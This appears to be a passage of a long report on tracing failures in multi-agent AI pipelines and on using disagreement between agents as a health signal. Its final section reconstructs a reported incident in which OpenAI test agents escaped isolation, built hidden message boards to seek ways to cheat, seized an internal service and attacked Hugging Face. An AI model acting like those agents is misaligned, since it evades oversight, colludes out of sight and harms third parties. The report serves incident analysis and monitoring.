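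In the second stage, the model writes a test for each subtask. The test specifies a goal, the conditions that should hold beforehand, the evidence to look at, and the criteria for success. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this a *virtual oracle* because it takes the place of a known right answer. CHIEF goes backwards through the subtasks and marks those whose results fail their tests. Within each marked subtask, it looks for agents that deviate, then for steps that deviate. If the test for the conversion required a rate valid on 12 May, CHIEF would mark converter-a's step. It might also mark the check, which approved a wrong figure.

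The third stage separates causes from consequences with a series of questions:

- Did the step receive valid input and still produce a wrong result? If so, the error began there. Converter-a received the correct 48,000 euros, so this would point to it.
- Did the agents go round in a loop? CHIEF blames the planner if it kept giving the same order despite error messages, and the agent carrying out the orders if the planner changed its approach and the results stayed wrong.
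- Did bad data arrive from an earlier step? CHIEF follows the data back to where it first went wrong. The checker's figure came from converter-a, so the checker would drop out.
- Did a later step repair the error? If it did, CHIEF assigns no responsibility for it.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that no single stage accounts for the gains. On the hand-designed team, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. Adding either of the other stages to the graph brought step accuracy to 22% and agent accuracy to 50 to 52%. With all three stages, step accuracy was 29% and agent accuracy was 78%.

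CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per run on the hand-designed team, compared with 22,000 for reading the log once and 432,000 for FAMAS, which has to rerun the task. However, FAMAS was better than CHIEF at finding the responsible step in those long logs.

In CHIEF's third stage, which Wang, Wu and colleagues call counterfactual, a model judges from the text what a correction would have changed. CHIEF does not rerun anything, and an invented link in the graph can mislead the model. The worked solutions come from the same two question collections as the benchmark, although CHIEF leaves out the question under examination. A company investigating an unusual pipeline may have no comparable solutions to give it.

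### Trained models and artificial failures

A company that investigates many failures might prefer a small model trained for this task. AgenTracer is based on an open model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it was trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. On Who&When, it beat much larger general models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18%.

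Another trained system, *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), scores each step without generating text. It took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model and had better step accuracy. *ASCon* (2026), also a trained system, allows for several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps, so it fits cases of joint responsibility better than methods that name a single agent.

Training requires many labelled failures, and labelling by experts is slow and expensive, so researchers often create failures artificially. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, and introduced an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the outcome changed from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failures, each labelled with the introduced error as the cause. A few may have failed for some other reason,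 since an agent that succeeded once can fail on a second attempt. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

A more serious problem is that artificial errors can be easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier whose input was the reasoning from a single step. It couldn't compare that step with the rest of the run, so it couldn't check whether the step was wrong. It still picked the right step in 100% of one system's runs in Who&When Pro and 95% of another's. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, picked the right step in 59% of the first system's runs.

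That system's logs had a second clue to the error's location: in 310 of its 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the artificial error. Xu and Gao trained language models on these runs, and the models scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9.

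The mix of failures in a benchmark can also affect which method scores higher. On AFTraj, which contains both artificial and natural failures, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each scored 50.3%. The classifier was right on 66% of the artificial failures and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48% and 55% respectively. A company's incidents are nearly all natural failures, so GPT-4.1 would work far better for it than the classifier, despite their equal overall scores.

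Training on artificial failures can still be useful. AgenTracer's training data included them, and AgenTracer outperformed simple prompting on the natural failures in Who&When. But a buyer should ask a vendor for results on natural failures, preferably from a pipeline like the buyer's.

### Replay gives a probability

All the methods above except FAMAS infer the cause from text. Replay lets an investigator test a suspected cause. For example, the investigator could rerun converter-a with version 15 of the rate table instead of version 14. If the checker then refused the invoice, that would be direct evidence that the payment depended on the old table.

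The first difficulty is restoring the run as it was. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for single coding agents fixing bugs in open-source software. They kept the original software environment, every command with its time limit, every result, the agent's messages, and a fingerprint of the changed files after each step. They also fixed the model and its settings. To restore a run, they reran its commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared each result with the recorded one, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps.

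Shen, Tang and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs (74%) exactly. The other 24 printed values that vary between executions, such as random codes or the order of items in an unordered list. The researchers discarded these runs because restarting from a different state would have tested a different history.

Company pipelines are likely to be harder to replay. The coding agents had no network access, so no outside data could change between the original run and the replay. If converter-a fetched its rate from a live service during a replay, it might get today's rate and return a correct figure, and the fault would disappear. The payer also must not send the money a second time. A replay therefore has to use stored responses instead of live ones. If an agent makes a request that it did not make in the original run, there is no stored response, and the investigator needs a data snapshot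 or a simulated service. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version that the agents used.

The second difficulty is randomness, which remains even if the investigator restores everything. Shen, Tang and colleagues therefore restart the agent many times from the same step and estimate V(*t*), the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step *t*. The loss at step *t* is V(*t* − 1) − V(*t*), and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

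In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when restarted from just after step 5, and in none of 32 when restarted from just after step 6. At step 6 it only searched for a file, but it was looking for the wrong part of the program and never returned to the right one. Three AI judges that read the log chose step 17, where the agent wrote out its mistaken diagnosis in full, as the responsible step, and a fourth chose step 49.

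Responsibility can also be divided between steps in proportion to the losses. Suppose an agent's chance of success starts at 60%, then falls to 50% at step 3, to 10% at step 4 and to zero at step 9. Step 4 accounts for two thirds of the loss, and steps 3 and 9 for a sixth each. In 30 of the 47 failed runs that the researchers measured, the loss was spread over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of it.

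Repeated restarts also give a workable definition of when failure is "inevitable", even though a lucky continuation is nearly always possible. Shen, Tang and colleagues place the *point of no return* where they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 15% and stays below it. If 24 restarts all fail, the upper limit on the chance of success is about 10%. By the same formula, the limit after a single failed restart is 73%, so one replay is very weak evidence that failure was inevitable.

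They used these measurements to check four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, that had read the logs and named what they judged to be the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. This figure understates the models' accuracy because the decisive step is itself uncertain. In simulations, the full procedure found the true largest loss only 28% of the time. A second result doesn't have this weakness. The researchers restarted the agent just before and just after 95 of the steps the models had blamed, and at 64 of them they measured no fall in the chance of success. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

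A human software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 were more careful about the ten successful runs. The engineer flagged one and Claude flagged none. But among the flagged steps that were tested, 5 of the engineer's 10 and 9 of Claude's 12 also showed no drop in the chance of success. Both reviewers looked for visible errors, and agents often went wrong earlier, while they were still exploring. These results come from single agents doing one kind of task, with two models from the same family, so the exact rates may not apply to multi-agent pipelines.

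Measuring one run took 331 restarts on average, which few companies could do for every incident. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a procedure that needs fewer restarts. A model picks up to three suspected steps from the log, the program corrects the input at each one, and the model checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30% to 33% and hardly changed agent accuracy.

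Restarting the invoice run without a change would not have helped, because converter-a would have used the old table every time. Shen, Tang and colleagues call a task *doomed* if the agent almost never succeeds at it from the start, and they exclude such tasks because there is no later step at which the chance of success is lost. The investigator has to change something between replays, and will only think to change the table if they already suspect it.

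### What people still have to decide

Automatic attribution may not be accurate enough to replace human analysts, and its accuracy is hard to measure because people often disagree about which agent and step to label as responsible.

Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the runs in LongRCA Bench. When two students independently labelled the same run, they named the same role in 66% of cases and the same step in 40%. In 38% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. On TraceElephant, three experts reached an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhao, Li and colleagues report higher scores, between 0.78 and 0.94, but their annotators all started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar.

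In each project, people discussed the disagreements and settled on one label, so the published labels look more certain than the first readings were. RCTA's score of 24% for the exact step is still well below the 40% rate at which two people agree. A score far above 40% could mean that a program reads logs better than individual annotators do, or only that it has learned the habits of the experts who settled the disputes.

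Programs identify the responsible agent far more reliably than the responsible step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may act many times in one run, so a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. This makes the agent's name less useful to an auditor than the step, because the auditor can open the log at a named step and check whether the error is there. If a program blames the orchestrator but picks the wrong step, the auditor has nothing to check, and the answer may be no more than a good guess about which agent usually fails.

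The benchmarks also look for causes only within the run. LongRCA Bench accepts only roles and steps that appear in the run's log, and the other benchmarks likewise look for an agent and a step within it. In the invoice example, the correct answer would be "converter-a, at the conversion". That would tell the company which agent produced the wrong figure, but not why the agent still had the old table, because that information is in the change records, outside the run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests a complete chain of provenance, so there is little evidence on how well programs can trace one.

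## Disagreement between agents as a measure of system health

Failure attribution starts after someone has noticed a failure, but disagreement between agents can help an operator notice one. If two agents answer the same question differently, the difference can serve as a warning before anyone knows which answer is right. The company with the 48,000-euro invoice got such a warning from its second converter but had no process for acting on it. Over many cases, a shift in the disagreement rate can also show that something in a pipeline has changed. The rate is a much less reliable measure of how often the agents are wrong, because it misses cases where they give the same wrong answer.

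### What to log for each comparison

Suppose the same company has two agents that each decide whether an employee's expense claim follows the travel policy. The log entry for one comparison might look like this:

```
comparison: 8841      time: 10:41:07
question:   claim-2207 (hash e19b), allowed under travel-policy v6?
agent-a     answer: allow     confidence: 0.93   model: model-x-2026-03
agent-b     answer: refuse    confidence: 0.71   model: model-y-2026-05
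exposure:   neither agent had seen the other's answer
settled_by: expenses officer, 10:58              result: refuse
checked:    3 weeks later, by internal audit     right answer: refuse
```

The hash of the question confirms that both agents received the same claim. Without it, an apparent disagreement might mean that they answered different questions. The logging program has to save each answer before the agents exchange messages, since agents often change their answers after seeing another's. Recording each agent's confidence helps to separate near ties from firm conflicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that choose opposite answers although they put the probability of the same option at 49% and 51%.

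A company can calculate a disagreement rate only if it logs every comparison, including the agreements. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a method that tests many models on one application and stores every model's result on every item. Finding disagreements later then takes a database query instead of a new experiment.

The last line of the entry is easy to leave out, or to fill in with whatever the expenses officer decided. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a model each judged which permissions an agent should have, and they disagreed on 20 of 60 records. A review found that the person was wrong in ten of these cases, the model was wrong in eight, and two were ambiguous. A log that treated the person as right by default would have recorded ten errors that the model didn't make.

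### Rate, kappa and entropy

If the two agents disagree on 90 of 500 claims, the disagreement rate, *d*, is 18%.

With more than two agents, the operator has to choose between counting the cases in which any agent differs and averaging the disagreement rate over all pairs. Suppose five agents each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another. Any two of them disagree on 18% of questions, but at least one of the five differs from the rest on 41%. The share of cases in which any agent differs will jump whenever someone adds an agent, so the pairwise average is easier to compare over time.

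A low rate can also be less impressive than it looks. If each agent allows 95% of claims, two agents that answered at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the agents agree on 96% of claims, κ is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58 out of a maximum of 1.

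Entropy measures how widely agents' answers to a single case are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that gave answer *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measured in bits.

| Split among five agents | Entropy (bits) | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 60% |
| 3–1–1 | 1.37 | 70% |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 2.32 | 100% |

A reviewer with time for only 20 cases could start with those that have the highest entropy.

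### How disagreement is related to error

If every question has exactly one right answer, then whenever two agents disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ therefore satisfy *e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*, where *d* is the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree 18% of the time, at least one of them has an error rate of at least 9%. The disagreement rate doesn't put an upper limit on the error rates, because two agents that always gave the same wrong answer would never disagree.

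With only two possible answers, the relation is exact. Two wrong agents must have given the same answer, so the agents disagree only when one is wrong and the other is right. Let *b* be the share of cases that both get wrong. Agent 1 is wrong alone in *e*₁ − *b* of cases and agent 2 in *e*₂ − *b*. Adding these gives:

*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

| Error rate of each agent | Both wrong (*b*) | Disagreement rate (*d*) |
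|---|---|---|
| 10%, independent errors | 1% | 18% |
| 10%, mostly shared errors | 8% | 4% |
| 2%, independent errors | 0.04% | 3.9% |

The last two rows show the main difficulty with using the disagreement rate as a measure of health. No one could distinguish 4% from 3.9% on 500 claims a day. Yet in one case both agents wrongly decide 40 claims a day without disagreeing, and in the other they wrongly decide about one claim every five days without disagreeing.

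When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong agents can also disagree with each other. If *s* is the share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer, *d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − *b* − *s*. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* compared two models on 321 questions from a US medical licensing exam. They disagreed on 64, or 20%, so their error rates had to sum to at least 20%. They also gave the same wrong answer to 13 questions, which only someone with the answer key could identify. These add 26 errors and raise the minimum to 28%.

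The two error rates also differ by at most *d*, so an operator who replaces a model can use the old model's known error rate to limit how high the new one's could be. If the two models agree on 96% of cases and the old one's error rate is 5%, the new one's is at most 9%.

If the operator knows the agents' error rates, a different correction for chance shows whether the agents tend to err on the same cases. Goel and colleagues describe error consistency, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the agents' accuracy. Two independent agents that are each 90% accurate would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so with two possible answers they would agree on 82%. Error consistency is 0 in the table's first row and (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.78, in the second. A high value is a bad sign here because it means that the agents are poor checks on each other.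 Goel and colleagues refine the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreements and to use the models' probabilities.

### A control chart for the daily rate

The disagreement rate normally varies from day to day. A control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, sets limits around a baseline so that people investigate only changes larger than chance would usually produce. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a baseline of 18% and 500 comparisons a day, this is 1.72 percentage points. Limits three standard deviations from the baseline are about 12.8% and 23.2%, so fewer than 65 or more than 115 disagreements in a day would raise an alarm.

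The chart below shows 12 invented days for the expense agents.

```
26%   |                   *  *
23.2% |------------------------------------  upper limit
20%   |    *           *
18%   | *     *     *           *            baseline
16%   |          *                 *
12.8% |------------------------------------  lower limit
 8%   |                               *  *
day     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
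```

The alarms on days 7 and 8 came after the company moved agent B to a new model, which it withdrew that evening. On day 11, a pipeline change began passing agent A's answer to agent B along with the claim. An operator who watched only for high disagreement rates would have mistaken the last two days for an improvement.

Such a chart detects large changes faster than small ones. If the true rate rose from 18% to 25%, the chart would raise an alarm on about 84% of days. If it rose only to 20%, the first alarm would take about 24 days on average. With 50 comparisons a day instead of 500, the limits would widen to 1.7% and 34.3%, and the chart would miss most changes. If the agents already shared most of their errors when the company measured the baseline, the chart will treat that state as normal.

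Chance alone pushes the disagreement rate outside three-sigma limits on about 0.3% of days, or roughly once a year. A company with separate charts for 20 kinds of task should expect about 20 false alarms a year. Checking more often produces many more false alarms unless the test accounts for it. *Who Drifted* (2026), on monitoring with AI judges, reran an ordinary significance test at every step and got a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. It recommends tests designed for continuous checking.

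Operators also have to decide whether to update the baseline. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents that learned from one another while some of the facts they needed kept changing. Their charts tracked a summary of the agents' responses rather than a disagreement rate, but the choice about the baseline is the same. Limits fixed at the start produced repeated alarms as the agents learned normally. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided these alarms and caught an agent that turned malicious over 10 steps. When the agent turned malicious over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and it largely escaped detection, while the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off. An operator can reduce it by also keeping a chart with a fixed baseline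 and resetting that baseline only after someone has examined and approved a change.

### What a rise or a fall can mean

A rise in the disagreement rate often means that one agent has changed and the other hasn't. The provider may have altered a model, or one agent may still be using last month's travel policy. If each log entry records the model and data versions, an investigator can split the rate by version and see where it changed. The claims may also have changed, for example because a new sales team books unusual trips whose claims are harder for both agents to judge.

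The disagreement rate can also rise because an agent improves. Suppose agents A and B each get 10% of cases wrong, including 8% that both get wrong, so that *d* is 4%. The company then gives agent B a better model that gets only 2% of cases wrong, all of which agent A also gets wrong. The disagreement rate doubles to 10% + 2% − 4%, or 8%, even though the pipeline makes fewer mistakes.

A fall in the disagreement rate is just as ambiguous. The agents may have improved, or the claims may have become easier. One agent may also have begun to copy the other, as on day 11, or the company may have moved both to the same model or the same outdated source. In those cases the rate falls because the agents no longer provide independent checks on each other.

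Some serious failures do not change the disagreement rate. If the company changes its travel policy and neither agent receives the new version, they will agree about as often as before while both apply the old policy. This is concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, found only two sources that monitored concept drift. Most monitoring relies on indirect signs because correct answers arrive late or never.

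A fixed set of cases with known answers helps to separate these explanations. *Who Drifted* calls this an anchor set. People label the cases in advance, and the operator regularly reruns them. The paper uses the set to detect changes in an AI judge, but the company could run both expense agents on 200 anchor claims each week and measure *e*₁, *e*₂ and *b* directly. If the live rate rises while the anchor results stay the same, the incoming claims have probably changed. If the anchor results move too, at least one agent has changed. Someone still has to relabel the anchor claims whenever the policy changes.

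### Separately built systems share mistakes

Engineers encountered correlated errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. The usual calculation of its benefit assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

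Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that the researchers first examined all appeared at both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the pattern. For example, more than one student had overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson had tested versions of one fairly small program, and they concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than theory predicts.

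Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language or the agent did not remove these shared failures.

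Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419. Comparison therefore protected well against one bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs shared.

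Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. Upgrading both expense agents would therefore probably reduce their errors, but comparing their outputs would miss a larger share of the errors that were left.

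Adding more models does not solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. They calculate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for *n* judges with average correlation *r*, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), gives the same result. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different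 companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Operators can trust a unanimous answer much more on some tasks than on others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels of four models, and *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers for each medical question.

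| Source | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.5% |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 23.1% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | Medical exams (MedQA) | 13.4% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | Medical exams (MedMCQA) | 22.3% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | Expert medicine (MedXpertQA) | 79.0% |

When models answer mathematics questions, their wrong answers tend to differ, so agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct, but in science and medicine models often share a misconception and agree on the same wrong answer. An ambiguous clause in an expense policy could well have the same effect, and the company would have to use its own expense claims to measure it.

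### Agents that see one another's answers

Many pipelines let agents discuss a question before settling on an answer. The discussion can end their disagreement without correcting the error behind it.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested agents on factual questions they had already answered correctly alone. When three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, the agents adopted it in 8% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The set-up mattered as much as the model. When the agent could not see its own earlier answer, the most resistant model adopted the wrong answer on 89% of questions, up from 8%. All four models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

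The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. When a question asks for the capital of the country where a landmark stands, the unstated intermediate step is identifying the country. In three of the four models, agents that had given in and stated the wrong capital still carried a detectable trace of the right country. Agents can therefore agree in their stated answers while still differing internally, though this doesn't show that those that gave in privately believed their first answer.

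Agents sometimes change their answers even without seeing a peer's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions and looked at 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answer, agents changed their own in 37% of cases. When shown their peers' answers, they changed 29% of the answers that had stayed the same in this control to match a peer's. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

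The debate made the agents agree more, but it did not improve the group's decisions over private reconsideration. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions in both cases, and the debate used 57% more tokens. The exact rates may not carry over to newer models. The comparison with a control is useful because without it, all the changes in the agents' answers would have looked like persuasion.

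*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found cases in which debate between agents produced worse answers than a simple vote. Debate can also increase disagreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%. A disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the log records whether the agents had already seen one another's answers.

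If the log has both the first and the final answers, the operator can measure how the discussion changed them. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines the *disagreement collapse rate* as the share of cases that did not end in agreement on the right answer, out of those in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. The operator needs the right answers to calculate it, which is another reason to fill in the last line of the log entry.

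### Disagreement as a trigger for review

Disagreement is more useful for choosing which cases to check than for estimating an overall error rate. *Beyond Leaderboards* reports that the team found the first silently wrong program translation in its testbed through a disagreement. They had already accepted the translation when a second model, tried only because it was cheaper, gave a different result.

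Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured this more systematically. They had a second model read the first model's answer and scored the answer by how improbable its tokens were under the second model, so a high score meant that the two models disagreed. On a broad knowledge test, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% when the score was the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. On some reading-comprehension tests, however, the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so these results are weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

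In *The record is part of the task* (2026), a model classified safety reports from two separate records of each event. Its two classifications differed in 11.3% of cases. For every review budget from 1% to 30%, reviewing these cases caught more errors than reviewing the same number of cases where the model was least confident. The study used a balanced set of reports, so the advantage might differ in daily use.

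Operators can also compare repeated runs of one model, which is simpler than maintaining two. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, three models graded cases of gum disease three times each. All four grading errors occurred where a model's three runs had split two to one. But Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a model's consistency was only a weak guide to accuracy, and was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. On graduate-level science questions, 77% of that model's results were highly consistent, and 48% of those were wrong.

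Reviewing only the claims on which the two expense agents disagree can miss many errors. If each agent is wrong on 10% of 500 claims a day and their errors are independent, at least one agent is wrong on 95 claims, and checking the 90 disagreements would find all but five of these. If each agent is still wrong on 10% of claims but both are wrong on the same 8%, at least one is wrong on 60, and checking the 20 disagreements would miss 40.

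The company should therefore also check a random sample of the agreements. With 25 a day, it would find about two shared errors a day in the second case, enough to reveal the problem within a week. *Unanimously Wrong* tested a more targeted method, asking the question again with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. Between 14% and 27% of wrong agreements changed, compared with 3% to 6% of correct ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of 746 agreed answers. Most wrong agreements stayed the same even with the counter-evidence, so the method helps rank cases for review but can't confirm that an agreed answer is correct.

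### When neither agent is wrong

The link between disagreement and error depends on a question having one right answer. Many questions that agents handle have several acceptable answers, and agents may also word the same answer differently. Critics can fairly object that in these cases the disagreement rate measures style or judgement rather than system health.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compares how four models classified 1,260 public comments on a proposed US food-retail rule. All four agreed on the main argument of 1.4% of comments when they could choose their own labels, and of 29.9% when they had to choose from 17 fixed categories. An operator can therefore remove a lot of apparent disagreement by comparing structured answers, such as "allow" or "refuse", or amounts within a stated tolerance.

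Much of the remaining disagreement was legitimate, because a shopkeeper's comment may be about both food waste and the burden on small businesses. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed categories suppressed this ambiguity without resolving it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed much more on texts that also divided human coders. An operator can still use this kind of disagreement to identify rules or questions that need clarifying. If the expense agents keep disagreeing about taxi fares, the taxi policy may be vague.

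An apparent model error is sometimes a fault in the data. *The record is part of the task* includes an audit of 168 cases in which a model appeared to have misread technicians' maintenance notes. In 126 of them, the note did not match the transaction on file, and 35 were errors by the model.

Checking disagreements on cases with known answers helps separate these causes. If past disagreements about hotel bills usually involved an error, while those about taxi fares usually didn't, the company can chart the two separately and send only hotel disputes to an urgent queue. People should set the known answers, since models tend to judge ambiguous cases alike. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that diagnosed students' mistakes in mathematics agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with human experts. Their majority vote matched the experts' labels no better than the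 best single model did.

All these results come from benchmarks, simulations or stored data. No published study appears to have tracked the disagreement rate in a deployed pipeline and tested whether it changed before failures. An operator with a complete log could run a first test on its own history by checking whether the rate left its limits in the days before each known incident, and how often it did so when nothing went wrong.

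## Incidents reconstructed from agent logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, and intended them to work in isolation. Agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and used it to look for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model powered about 95% of these agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product, powered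 the rest. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Three investigations followed, each using different records. Hugging Face had the logs of its own platform and some from the attackers' side. OpenAI had its security alerts and the machines the agents had compromised. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They had the agents' transcripts and a copy of the message board.

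### What Hugging Face could rebuild

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company found the intrusion after a language model sorting its security data picked out several signals that turned out to be connected. Staff then gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, and the agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours, and the company estimates that it would normally have taken days.

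Hugging Face first sent the log to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and used it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem two weeks later, and OpenAI had to give them access to its model without the filters. A company can't count on such an exception during an emergency, so Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model beforehand.

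Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Reviewing each action for one minute would take a person about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Most of the actions achieved nothing. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes a longer extract, in which the company explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path.

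The timeline depends heavily on logs that Hugging Face could easily have missed. The agents worked from a hijacked sandbox, an isolated computing environment that belonged to neither company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them to entries from its own platform. Its own logs alone would have shown what reached its machines but little of the agents' preparation. The 17,600 actions are only those it recovered, so the true total could be higher.

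### How long each episode went unnoticed

The attack on Hugging Face was one of a series of episodes involving OpenAI's agents between May and July. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face's own timeline also includes the lockout there.

| Episode | Began | Noticed | Delay | What drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board, during training | 12 May | About 26 May | About 2 weeks | An internal team saw an agent using it |
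| Takeover of the package service | 26 June | 27 June, as a network scan | About 1 day | A security tool |
| The same takeover | 26 June | 5 July, as a takeover | 9 days | An outage |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, seen from there | 11 July | By 13 July | At most 2.5 days | Connected security signals |
| New message board and the attack, seen from OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | Unusual use of internal accounts |

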